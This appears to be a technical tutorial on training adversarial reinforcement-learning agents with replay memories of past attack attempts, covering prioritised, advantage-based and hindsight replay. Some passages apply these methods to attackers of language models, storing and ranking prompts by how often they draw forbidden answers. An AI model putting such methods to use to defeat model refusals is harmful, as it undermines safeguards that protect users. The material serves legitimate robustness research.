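# Training adversarial agents on a replay memory of past attack attempts

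## How an adversary is trained and what experience replay does

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. An adversarial agent, or adversary, is one whose reward rises when another agent, the victim, does badly. The victim policy is the rule the victim uses to choose its actions. Researchers train adversaries to find faults in a policy before anyone relies on it, and to supply difficult cases for training a more robust one.

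Most attempts against a competent victim fail, and every attempt takes simulator time, wears down a robot or uses queries to a language model. Some adversaries therefore keep a record of their past attempts, including failed ones, and train on it many times. This technique descends from experience replay, which dates from the early 1990s. Experience replay became widely known after 2013, when a team at DeepMind used it in the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

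### The adversary's decision problem

One example is the simulated walking robot in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which has two legs, a torso and six driven joints, and moves in a single plane. Its state is a list of 17 numbers, including the angles and velocities of the joints. At each time step, the victim policy reads the state and chooses an action that drives the joints. The adversary reads the same state and chooses four numbers as its action, giving two components of force on each foot. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and both actions, then gives the victim a reward r and the adversary −r.

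A transition is one such step, stored as state, action, reward and next state. An episode is a run of transitions from a start to a fall or a time limit, and for the adversary each episode is one attack attempt. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The adversary aims for a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of discounted rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k and γ is between 0 and 1.

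Suppose the walker earns 1 for each step it completes upright, a fall ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. A push that brings the walker down after three more steps gives the adversary a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or −2.71. A push after which the walker recovers and never falls gives −10. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, so these two returns are the action values of the two pushes. The state value V(s) is the average action value over the actions the policy would choose. If the policy picks each push half of the time, V(s) is about −6.4. The first push then has an advantage of about 3.6, the amount by which its action value exceeds V(s).

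When two agents share a simulator, the best action for each depends on what the other does, so the problem is a game. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) shows that it becomes a single-agent problem if the victim's policy is frozen. Let T(s, a, v) be the distribution of next states when, in state s, the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action v. If v always comes from the same policy, the victim's choice can be folded into a new transition rule that depends only on s and a. The victim is then effectively part of the simulator's physics. The result is a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Training the adversary requires running the victim and observing what happens, but not access to the victim's weights. Gleave and colleagues defend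 the assumption of a frozen victim on practical grounds, since engineers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged.

The same reduction works when the adversary can only falsify what the victim sees. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats the false state ŝ as the adversary's action. The probability of moving from the true state s to the next state s′ is then the sum, over the victim's actions a, of π(a | ŝ) × p(s′ | s, a), because the victim's policy π chooses an action based on the false state, but the action's effect depends on the true one. The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's expected reward, with a large penalty for any ŝ too far from s. An optimal policy for this process produces the worst perturbation that the limits permit. In the paper's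 small grid example, the victim uses an exact table of best moves instead of a neural network, yet an adversary that shifts its reported position by one cell makes it walk into a trap repeatedly. The victim fails because its policy was optimal only for honest observations, not because of approximation error.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises the construction to all the standard attacks on a finished policy. An attacker who knows the environment and the victim policy can compute the optimal attack by planning. An attacker who does not can learn one with any off-the-shelf learning algorithm. When rewards take finitely many values, or when the attacker does not alter them, the attacker's problem is only polynomially larger than the victim's, and learning requires only polynomially more samples. This guarantee has little bearing on a walker whose state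 is a point in a continuous 17-dimensional space, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when a neural network replaces the table. But the attacker can still choose any learning algorithm, including those that learn from a replay memory.

### What an adversary may control

Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, survey attacks on what an agent observes and on the dynamics of its environment. The main points of entry are these:

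- The victim's observations. The adversary alters sensor readings or pixels within a set limit, and the true state stays as it was. Noise in a car's GPS signal is a natural counterpart.
- The victim's actions, or forces on its body. The adversary changes a command before it reaches the motors, or pushes the robot, and so alters the true state. In a simulator it can also change friction or mass.
- An opponent's body. The adversary plays a second character in the same environment and influences the victim only by moving.
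- The starting state. The adversary picks the position, speed or layout from which the victim begins, and then does nothing more.
- Prompts. Where the victim is a language model, the adversary's action is a piece of text, and the reward comes from a test applied to the model's reply.

The choice affects how an attack works and how often it is rewarded. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary the body of a humanoid robot tasked with stopping another humanoid from reaching a finish line. The adversary received a single reward at the end of each episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It learned to collapse on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86% of episodes, against 47% for a normal opponent. When the experimenters replaced the victim's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position, the victim won 99% of the time, so the adversary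 had been winning by changing what the victim saw rather than by blocking it. Training the adversary took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

Adversaries that learn from reward can also be more effective than attacks built on a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues compared their learned adversary with the strongest earlier attack on observations in two simulated walking tasks. The earlier attack cut the victim's reward to less than a tenth of its normal level. With the learned adversary, the victim moved in the opposite direction and received a strongly negative reward.

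### Alternating training on fresh data

Pinto and colleagues also wanted to make the walker itself more robust. They treated simulator errors as extra forces, and trained the victim (which they call the protagonist) together with an adversary that supplied such forces. Their procedure, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, starts with two random policies and alternates between updating each one. The program first fixes the adversary's policy, runs a batch of episodes with both agents, updates the victim on its own actions and rewards, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. It then fixes the victim's policy and trains the adversary the same way on new batches. The cycle ran 500 times for most tasks.

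Both agents learned with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage while limiting how far the policy can move in one update. TRPO is an on-policy method. It estimates how the return would change if the current policy shifted slightly, so it needs episodes produced by that policy or one very close to it. The algorithm therefore collects new episodes before each update and does not store old ones, so a series of pushes that fells the walker influences only one update. An off-policy method can also learn from data produced by older or quite different policies. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversary with proximal policy optimisation, a related method that also needs new episodes for each update, and Zhang and colleagues also trained theirs with policy gradients. Early work on adversaries thus usually did not use a replay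 memory.

The adversary learned sensible attacks. In a task where a cart balances a pole, it learned to push the pole in the direction the cart was already moving fast. A push the other way would have been less effective, since the cart could have slowed down to steady the pole. The best walker trained against an adversary scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for the best one trained by TRPO alone. For a simulated half-cheetah, the best scores were 5,444 with an adversary and 5,093 without. On a hopping and a swimming robot the best policies were about level, though the average over 50 training runs per task favoured adversarial training on all four. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, because an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success. They did not compare their adversary with one that kept its old episodes, so their results don't show whether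 a memory would have helped.

### From Q-learning to the replay buffer

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates action values directly. After a transition from state s to s′ with action a and reward r, it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′ and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The method is off-policy because of the maximum. The formula uses the best next action according to the present estimates, whatever the agent in fact did next, so the transition may come from an agent that was acting at random or from a policy abandoned long ago.

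The basic algorithm uses each transition once and then discards it. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) listed experience replay among three ways to speed up learning. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) defined it as remembering past experiences and repeatedly presenting them to the learning algorithm as if the agent were living through them again. Lin tested replay on a 25-by-25 grid where an agent gathered food and fled from four enemies. After each game, the agent replayed whole episodes from its last 100, strongly favoring recent ones. It replayed twelve episodes at first and four later on, running through each one backwards. It skipped any action that its current policy had become very unlikely to choose, because a neural network trained repeatedly on bad actions can come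 to underestimate good ones. Replay made learning significantly faster but did not significantly change the level the agents finally reached.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the memory and enlarged it. Their deep Q-network estimates Q with a convolutional neural network, whose input is the last four frames of the game. The store of past transitions, or replay buffer, works in a loop:

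1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value or, with a small probability, a random one. It stores the resulting transition in the buffer.
2. It draws a minibatch of 32 transitions from the buffer, each with equal probability.
3. For each of them it computes a target y. If the episode ended there, y = r. Otherwise y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
4. It adjusts the network's weights by one gradient step that reduces the squared difference between y and Q(s, a).
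5. Once the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest one.

The buffer held the most recent one million frames of a ten-million-frame training run. By the end it contained nothing from the first nine tenths of training, including the early period of mostly random play. The network trained on one minibatch of 32 transitions each time a new transition was stored, so each transition was drawn 32 times on average before it left the buffer, whatever the buffer's size. A larger buffer spreads those 32 uses over a longer period.

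The network outperformed all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. In 2015 the DeepMind group published a version in *Nature* that played 49 games at a level comparable to a professional tester. That version still sampled randomly from memory, and it kept the targets steadier by updating them only at intervals.

### The reasons for replay, and the case of the adversary

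Lin used replay so that an agent could learn more from experiences that are undesirable to repeat, such as those in which it suffers damage. Replay also helps because one-step Q-learning passes credit backwards slowly. Suppose that an adversary receives 1 when the walker falls and 0 otherwise, that all estimates start at 0, that α is 1 and γ is 0.9, and that three pushes in a row bring the walker down. One pass through the three transitions, in order, changes only the estimate for the last push, which becomes 1. The second pass raises the estimate for the middle push to 0.9, and the third raises the estimate for the opening push to 0.81. An adversary that discards the episode after one pass learns nothing from it about the opening push. Lin's backward replay would set all three values in a single pass. TRPO avoids this delay because it scores whole stretches of an episode at once, but it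 still gets only one update from the episode.

Mnih and colleagues added a statistical reason for using replay. Gradient descent works best on independent samples, but successive transitions are very similar, since a walker in mid-stride is in nearly the same stride a moment later. A random draw from a large buffer is much closer to independent than the last 32 steps are. Mnih and colleagues also describe a related danger, which is that the current policy determines the data it learns from next. If the best action at present is to move left, most samples come from the left-hand side, and the estimates can oscillate or diverge. A buffer reduces the oscillation by averaging over many past policies.

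A third reason to train an adversary with replay is that its successes are rare. Lin already mentioned rare experiences, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) lists among replay's benefits that a rare experience can be used for more than one update. An agent playing Atari scores often in many games, but an adversary facing a good victim may get nearly all its useful information from a handful of attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a fresh batch of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no success at all, in which case an on-policy update has no example of what works. Even when a batch does contain a success, on-policy training discards it before collecting the next batch, whereas a replay buffer keeps it until newer data displace it.

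Uniform sampling exploits this only in part. If one stored transition in 1,000 belongs to a successful attack, about 3% of minibatches of 32 will include one. This is one reason to use prioritised schemes, which draw some items more often than others. But heavy reuse of a few successes can also mislead the agent. Lin illustrated the general problem with an action that brings a severe penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise. An agent that trains repeatedly on one lucky outcome will learn to treat the action as harmless. An adversary can make the same error with a push that fells the walker one time in five, if it replays the fall but not the four recoveries. Failed attempts therefore belong in the memory because they provide evidence of how reliable an attack is.

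Lin noted that experience replay requires the laws governing the agent's environment to stay fixed or change only slowly, because old experiences may otherwise become irrelevant or harmful. For an adversary, those laws include the victim's policy. The condition therefore holds when the victim is frozen, but not when it trains in alternation with the adversary, as the walker did in the work of Pinto and colleagues. In that case, a stored attack that succeeded against an earlier version of the victim may no longer work.

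## What an attack memory stores and how attempts are drawn from it

The designer of an adversary's replay memory has to decide what each entry contains, which entry to delete when space runs out, and how often to train on the rest. How often each entry is used in training can change which attacks the adversary learns to use most.

### Transitions, whole attempts and prompts

The smallest entry is a single transition of state, action, reward and next state, which is all that Q-learning needs. Laux (2019), in *Deep adversarial reinforcement learning for object disentangling*, built such a memory for an adversary that controls a robot arm during the opening steps of an episode, before the victim takes over, and tries to leave it in a position from which the victim will do badly. Each agent has its own buffer. For a step that leads to state s′, the adversary's reward is −V(s′), where V is the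 current estimate of the victim's return from that state. This reward goes out of date as the victim learns, even though the arm would still move in the same way. Laux's algorithm stores the reward computed at the time, but a program could recompute it from the stored s′ and the latest V before each use. Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020) presented the framework again in a shorter paper, *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*.

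A memory of whole attempts suits tasks in which the reward arrives only at the end. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, train language models on puzzles, mathematics and web search, and keep up to 50,000 complete episodes. Each entry holds the prompt, the model's replies and their log-probabilities, the environment's observations, the reward, the training step when the episode took place, and a priority. They train with a policy gradient, which assumes fresh data, so each replayed action needs the importance weight π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s). An action that had probability 0.2 when the model took it and has probability 0.05 now gets a weight of 0.25.

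An adversary may also need the probability of the victim's action. The adversary treats the victim's choice as part of the transition rule, so a change in the victim alters how often the stored next state would follow. If the entry records the victim's action v and its probability at the time, π(v | s), the entry's weight can be multiplied by π_new(v | s) / π(v | s). For example, the walking robot might have fallen because it responded to a push with a misplaced step, which it chose 40% of the time. If further training reduces this to 2%, the weight is multiplied by 0.05 and the fall contributes very little to the estimate. An entry with only the usual four items lacks the information for this correction. If the victim is frozen, the ratio is always 1 and the extra fields are unnecessary.

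*Competitive Experience Replay* (Liu, Trott and colleagues, 2019) does store two agents' states and actions in one record, though for a different reason. Its agents, A and B, learn the same task separately, and the program pairs their episodes arbitrarily. When it draws a minibatch, it subtracts 1 from A's reward at any state close to one that B visited, and adds 1 to B's reward for each such match. The reward used in training therefore depends on what else is in the minibatch.

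When the victim is a language model and the attack is one message, an entry can consist of only the prompt, the reply and a score. Some of the language-model attackers described later rank their stored prompts by this score. A model often gives different replies to the same prompt, so a record of three successes in ten tries is more informative than the score from a single try. The entry should also record which version of the victim was attacked.

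### Uniform sampling and what to delete

The simplest rule gives each of the N stored entries the same chance:

P(i) = 1/N

Mnih and colleagues combined uniform sampling with first-in-first-out deletion, in which each new entry replaces the oldest. Uniform sampling adds no bias of its own, but it can be slow to draw new entries. The Atari agents in *Prioritized Experience Replay* stored a million transitions and drew 32 for every four that arrived. With uniform sampling at that rate, an average of 125,000 more transitions arrive before a new one is first drawn. An adversary's first successful attack would wait just as long in a memory with the same settings.

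First-in-first-out deletion also discards everything from the early part of training. Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of the whole run. It stores the first N entries, then accepts the t-th entry with probability N/t and puts it in the place of a randomly chosen old one. Every entry seen so far then has the same probability, N/t, of being in the memory. If this probability was N/(t − 1) after t − 1 arrivals, an old entry in the memory is replaced at the next step with probability N/t × 1/N = 1/t. It survives with probability (t − 1)/t, so its probability of being in the memory after t arrivals is N/(t − 1) × (t − 1)/t = N/t.

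After ten million transitions, the entries in a first-in-first-out memory of one million are half a million steps old on average. A reservoir of the same size contains about one in ten transitions from every period, with an average age of five million steps. The older transitions are useful against a frozen victim, because early attacks are still valid and may differ from later ones. If the victim keeps learning, however, most of the reservoir was collected against outdated versions of it.

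A memory can also delete its least useful entries first. Bu and Chang (2020), in *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay*, apply priorities when they store and replace entries as well as when they sample, and report higher scores than ordinary prioritised replay on many Atari games. Ma and colleagues delete the entry with the lowest priority. *Prioritized Experience Replay* warns that deletion is more final than a low sampling probability, so it may require more care to preserve variety. It suggests tracking the age of entries and keeping enough old ones to prevent cycles. An adversary and a learning victim could fall into such a cycle if the victim forgets its defence against an attack that has been deleted from the memory.

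Near-duplicates are a particular problem for adversaries, which tend to repeat an attack once it works. If a memory contains 50 copies of one attack and a single different one, all with equal priority, 98% of draws go to the copies. A filter can admit a new attempt x only if its distance from every stored attempt exceeds a threshold h:

min_j d(x, x_j) > h

The distance could compare sequences of forces, or numerical representations of two prompts. But a filter that drops repeats also discards evidence of how reliably an attack works. If the same push fails four times and then knocks the walker over, the memory should merge the five attempts into one entry with a count of tries and successes. A milder alternative keeps all entries and raises the priority of unusual ones. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) takes this approach for agents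 that learn from images, using measures of novelty and surprise to set the priorities.

### Prioritised replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* uses an artificial task to show why unequal sampling can help. The agent moves along a row of n states. In each state, one of two actions takes it forward and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. Random play reaches the reward with probability 2^−n, so the memory fills with near-identical failures and holds very few transitions from a success. An oracle that always replayed the transition that would most reduce the overall error needed exponentially fewer updates than uniform replay. An adversary that needs a long chain of correct pushes to make a good walker fall has a similar memory, with many failures and few successes.

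No real program has this oracle. Prioritised replay uses the size of the temporal-difference error as a substitute, because a large error means that the present estimate predicts the stored outcome badly. The priority and the sampling probability are

p_i = |TD error_i| + ε

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_j p_j^α

The small constant ε ensures that every entry can be drawn. The exponent α sets how strongly priorities affect sampling, and at α = 0 sampling is uniform. A new transition receives the highest priority in the memory, so it is likely to be drawn early. Each time a transition is drawn, the program replaces its priority with the newly computed error. It does not recompute the other priorities, since that would require a pass through the whole memory.

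Random sampling is less simple than always replaying the transition with the largest error, but it reduces three problems with that rule. A transition with a small error on its first use might never be replayed, a chance outcome could produce a misleadingly large error, and the network would train repeatedly on a small, unvaried set. A variant uses p_i = 1/rank(i), where the largest error has rank 1, so that one extreme error cannot dominate the draws.

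Unequal sampling changes the average outcome that the network sees, and with it the values that the network learns. An importance weight compensates:

w_i = (1 / (N P(i)))^β

The program divides all weights by the largest, so that no weight can enlarge an update, and then multiplies each update by its weight w_i. Setting β to 1 fully corrects the bias. The experimenters raised β gradually to 1 on Atari games because they reasoned that bias matters most near the end of training. For the version based on error size, they chose α = 0.6 and a starting β of 0.4.

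Prioritised replay raised the deep Q-network's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. With Double DQN, a stronger baseline, the median over 57 games rose less, from 111% to 128%. These games were nearly deterministic, but an adversary often faces a victim that acts partly at random. The error on a lucky or unlucky outcome then never shrinks to zero, so the transition keeps a high priority even when there is nothing more to learn from it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* discusses ranking transitions by how much their error has recently changed, but preliminary tests showed no improvement.

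*Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) also raises the priority of the steps that led up to an important transition. In an attack of several pushes, the adversary would then sample the opening pushes from memory soon after the one that brought the walker down, and would give them their share of the credit earlier.

### Advantage-based replay and the four-attempt example

Because prioritised replay uses the absolute value of the error, an outcome much worse than expected gets as high a priority as one much better. Laux considered this a drawback in adversarial training. The thesis was mainly concerned with the victim, whose successes become rare when an opponent picks its starting positions. The proposed remedy, advantage-based replay, keeps the formula for P(i) and changes the priority to

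p_i = exp(A(s_i, a_i))

where A is the advantage. A second version uses p_i = max(A(s_i, a_i), ε). Both favour actions that did better than the current policy's average, and the same rules could serve an adversary whose successes are rare. Laux tested both versions on the robot-arm task, and a later section describes the results.

The program can compute the advantage from learned estimates of Q and V, or use the temporal-difference error in its place. This substitution is justified when the error is r + γV(s′) − V(s), because if V is accurate, the error's average over possible outcomes is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The Q-learning error, r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), is unsuitable because it averages zero for good and bad actions alike once Q is accurate. Even with the first error, a single value depends on both the quality of the action and the luck of the outcome.

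The table gives the probability of drawing each of four stored attack attempts with errors of +2, +0.5, −0.5 and −2. These errors also serve as the advantage estimates, α is 1, and ε is ignored. Prioritised replay divides each absolute error by the sum of all four, which is 5. Exponential advantage divides the exponential of each error (7.39, 1.65, 0.61 and 0.14) by the sum of all four, which is about 9.78. The last column covers a separate case, a push that ends the attempt at once and knocks the walker over one time in five. The reward is 1 if the walker falls and 0 otherwise, so the correct value of the push is 0.20. The column shows the value that the adversary would eventually learn if it replayed a large record of tries without importance weights.

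| Sampling rule | +2 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | Learned value of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Exponential advantage | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Max version | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | close to 1 |

Prioritised replay treats surprising successes and surprising failures alike, while exponential advantage makes 92% of its draws from the two attempts that beat expectations. All the rules that draw attempts unequally overrate the push. Under prioritised replay, the learned value V settles at one third, where the pull of the successes, 0.2 × (1 − V)², equals the pull of the failures, 0.8 × V². Exponential advantage draws each success e times as often as each failure, so V settles at 0.40.

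Importance weights correct this bias. In the four-attempt case with β = 1, the weights under prioritised replay are 0.625 for the two large errors and 2.5 for the two small ones, or 0.25 and 1 after division by the largest. The adversary sees the surprising attempts four times as often but gives each a quarter of the weight, so the average update points in the same direction as under uniform sampling. The same holds for advantage-based replay, so its tilt towards successes affects the average update only while β is below 1, and the update is then biased.

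Exponential advantage is also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the errors become +4, +1, −1 and −4, and the best attempt accounts for 95% of the draws instead of 76%. Under prioritised replay, its share would still be 40%. The effective priority under the exponential rule is exp(αA), so anyone who uses the rule has to tune α to the task's rewards.

### Fixed shares of successes and failures

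A cruder rule needs no value estimates. *Prioritized Experience Replay* describes a method that Narasimhan and colleagues used in 2015 for text-based games. It puts experiences with positive and negative rewards into separate buckets and fills a fixed fraction of each minibatch from each. For an adversary, the buckets would hold successful and failed attempts. If a share f comes from the N_s successes and the rest from the N_f failures, the probabilities are

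P(i) = f / N_s for a success, and P(i) = (1 − f) / N_f for a failure

Reserving a fraction f of each minibatch for successful attempts guarantees that every update includes some, however rare they are in the memory. With f = 0.25, a minibatch of 32 always contains eight successes.

The distortion can be severe, though. If one stored attempt in 1,000 succeeded, each success is drawn 333 times as often as each failure. A push that failed four times out of five would then appear to work about 99% of the time. The importance weight removes this error too, because it depends only on P(i). A designer who omits the weight should at least choose f close to the true success rate of the attacks that matter, or rerun the attacks the adversary uses most to check them.

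### Recency and the schemes of 2025 and 2026

Several sampling rules draw old entries less often than new ones. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) describes one called focused experience replay, which samples entries by age alone. It draws ages from a half-normal distribution, so the probability of drawing an entry of age Δ is proportional to exp(−Δ² / 2σ²).

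Ma and colleagues combine age with priority. Their rule is

p_i = (|r_i| + ε) × exp(−Δ_i / τ)

where r_i is the reward for the whole episode, Δ_i is the number of training steps since the program collected it, and τ sets the speed of decay. With τ = 500, a priority halves every 347 steps. An episode with a reward of 3 falls behind a fresh one with a reward of 1 after about 550 steps. The exponential form comes from a bound on the effective sample size, the number of fresh episodes that would give an equally good estimate. This number shrinks exponentially as the current policy moves away from the one that produced the data. Ma and colleagues assume that the policy moves at a steady rate, and describe this step as heuristic.

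One study compared training without replay, prioritised replay without decay, and prioritised replay with decay. On a question-answering task with a search engine, the best success rates were 51%, 34% and 74%, respectively. On a simple version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the best scores were 0.49, −0.91 and 2.30. The results depended heavily on the decay parameter τ. In Sokoban, a τ of 1,000 gave a score of 1.50, while 1,500 gave −0.90, about the same as replay without decay. In a different game, 1,000 was the best setting. Replay brought no benefit on tasks that the model could learn quickly without it. The comparison shows that old high-priority episodes can harm training, but it does not show that prioritisation helped, because no run combined uniform sampling with the same decay.

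Under this rule, if a failed attack earns 0 and a successful one earns 1, an adversary will almost never replay a failure, because the priority is |r| + ε. The decay accounts for changes in the learner's own policy. If the victim is also changing, its changes make old data misleading too, at their own rate, and a single τ would have to cover both.

Prioritised level replay does the opposite and favours items that it has not drawn for a while. The items are levels, meaning configurations of the environment such as a maze layout. The method dates from 2021, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it with

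P(i) = (1 − λ) × h(S_i)^(1/T) / Σ_j h(S_j)^(1/T) + λ × (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

Here S_i is a score for how much the agent may still learn from level i, h converts scores into weights, and T sets how strongly differences in score affect those weights. The number c is the total of draws so far, C_i is the value of c when the program last drew level i, and λ balances the two parts. Returning to old levels makes sense because the levels stay valid and only their scores go out of date, which a new run corrects. An adversary that attacks by choosing starting states can use the same rule.

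*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It prioritizes whole problems instead of transitions, and the model makes a new attempt at each chosen problem. Problems that the model always solves, or cannot yet solve, stay in the store and are re-tested periodically. For an adversary that trains alongside its victim, this suggests keeping attacks that have stopped working and retrying them occasionally, in case the victim has lost its defence.

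Other recent schemes change what counts as informative. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) prioritises samples for which the model's estimated accuracy is furthest from the observed result. An adversary could similarly rank attacks by the gap between their predicted and actual success rates. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), which concerns computer network defence, adapts prioritised replay to data that shift between training rounds. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) compares its method with an older one that learns the sampling rule. In the older method, a second policy accepts or rejects uniformly drawn candidates and is rewarded by the improvement in the agent's score since the last evaluation. This avoids a hand-made formula, but the feedback is indirect and arrives only once per evaluation.

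### Two uses for failed attempts

A failed attack with its original label lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to it, so the adversary chooses them less often. The effect is largest when the adversary expected success, because the error is then large and negative, and prioritised replay will draw the attempt often. Sampling by exponential advantage gives the same attempt about 1% of the draws in the four-attempt example, so the adversary takes longer to correct its overestimate of the attack. Once the adversary expects failure, another failed attempt has almost no effect, and an early memory that contains only failures gives no indication of what to do instead.

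Hindsight relabelling extracts such a hint. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain it with a hockey player who misses the net on the right. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their agent receives a goal as part of its input, together with the state. After each episode, the program does the following:

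1. It stores every transition with the original goal and the original reward.
2. It picks another goal that the episode did reach, in the simplest case the final state.
3. It recomputes the reward of each transition for this new goal.
4. It stores the transitions a second time, with the new goal and reward.

An off-policy method can then learn from both copies. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this on a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. A deep Q-network solved the task only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved up to 50, because it could still learn from each failure how to reach some string. The new goal can also come from a later point in the same episode, from anywhere in the episode, or at random from past experience. According to *ACDER* (2020), goals from later in the episode worked best in the original tests,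 with four or eight extra goals per transition. With four, relabelled copies make up 80% of the memory.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward, that a known function gives the goal any state achieves, and that the choice of goal does not affect how the environment behaves. For an adversary, the last assumption holds only if its goal affects the victim solely through the adversary's actions.

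Relabelling makes sense when an adversary has many possible targets and wants to be able to reach any of them. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) studies attacks that make a victim actively pursue a goal the attacker chooses. If the adversary tries to steer a vehicle to one place and the vehicle ends up in another, the attempt is a valid example of how to steer it to the second place. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) extends relabelling to discrete sets of tasks, so the targets could also be types of failure, such as a fall, a collision or a departure from the road. An adversary that causes a collision while attempting a different failure could then store the attempt as a success for the collision goal.

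Hindsight relabelling makes little sense when the adversary's only goal is to make the victim fail. If the walker absorbs a push and carries on, the only outcome that can serve as a new goal is that the walker is still upright. A program could record the adversary's goal as having the walker upright two metres further on, but an adversary trained on this learns to leave the walker alone. Liu and colleagues point out that hindsight relabelling assumes that what an agent learns about arbitrary goals will carry over to the real one. When the victim is a language model, it is worth relabelling a prompt that obtains a different forbidden answer from the intended one, but not a prompt that gets a plain refusal.

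Relabelling can also make a lucky outcome look reliable. Suppose a push makes the walker fall to the left one time in five and to the right otherwise. If the program relabels each episode only with the fall that occurred, every relabelled example for "left" is a success, and the push seems to cause a left fall every time. Keeping copies with the original goals corrects this only if the adversary often aimed for the left and missed. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reduces the risk by running the agent again on the new task. Its system collects written advice for language-model agents. It takes "what went wrong" from a failed run and "what to do" from the same behaviour under a task that the behaviour accomplishes. Relabelling raised the share of successes in the mix of runs from half to about two thirds, which left enough failures to guard against overconfidence, and it improved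 success rates on every benchmark.

Recent work also applies relabelling to the agent an attacker would target. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) selects either the new goals with the highest temporal-difference error, mixed with some random choices, or the most novel ones. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robots that follow spoken or written instructions. When a robot fails at a task it cannot yet solve, the method relabels the attempt with the task the robot did accomplish, so that progress on such tasks carries over to the original one.

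### Learning only from attempts that beat expectations

Self-imitation learning leaves failures out altogether. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, store each state and action with the return R that followed. The replayed loss for the policy is

−log π(a | s) × max(R − V(s), 0)

Minimising this loss raises the probability of a past action in proportion to how far its return R exceeded the current estimate V(s). If the return was lower, the loss is zero and the entry has no effect. The sampling priority is the same quantity, max(R − V(s), 0), so the program rarely draws an entry that would have no effect. If the four numbers in the earlier example stand for R − V(s), the sampling probabilities are 0.80, 0.20, 0 and 0, as in the max version of advantage-based replay. However, advantage-based replay changes only the sampling, so a failure that is drawn still lowers the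 estimate, whereas self-imitation gives it no weight.

The agent still learns from failures, because self-imitation supplements an ordinary on-policy method. In the Atari experiments, the agent made four self-imitation updates for each update on fresh data, which included failures. The combination did well on several games with rare rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door. With the on-policy method alone, it often found the key but did not learn to fetch it reliably. With self-imitation, it learned to do so soon after its first success and went on to find the door. An adversary could similarly build on a first push that unbalances the walker. Oh and colleagues add that self-imitation can do harm when a small nearby reward does not lead to larger ones. An adversary might, for example, repeat an attack that slows the walker slightly instead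 of learning a longer one that would topple it.

The theoretical argument for the method relies on a past return being a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve, which holds when the environment is deterministic. If the victim acts partly at random, a high return may be due to luck. For the push that works one time in five, self-imitation alone would drive the estimated value towards 1, and only the on-policy updates pull it back.

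Self-imitation also has trouble when the victim learns. In the walker example of the previous section, the successful push had a return of −2.71 and V(s) was about −6.4, a gap of 3.6. If the adversary learns to use the push regularly, V(s) rises towards −2.71, the gap closes, and the stored push stops contributing to training. But if the victim learns to withstand every push, V(s) falls towards −10. The gap then grows towards 7.3, and self-imitation trains the adversary twice as strongly on an attack that no longer works.

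## Theory: when old attempts remain valid, compared with deep Q-learning

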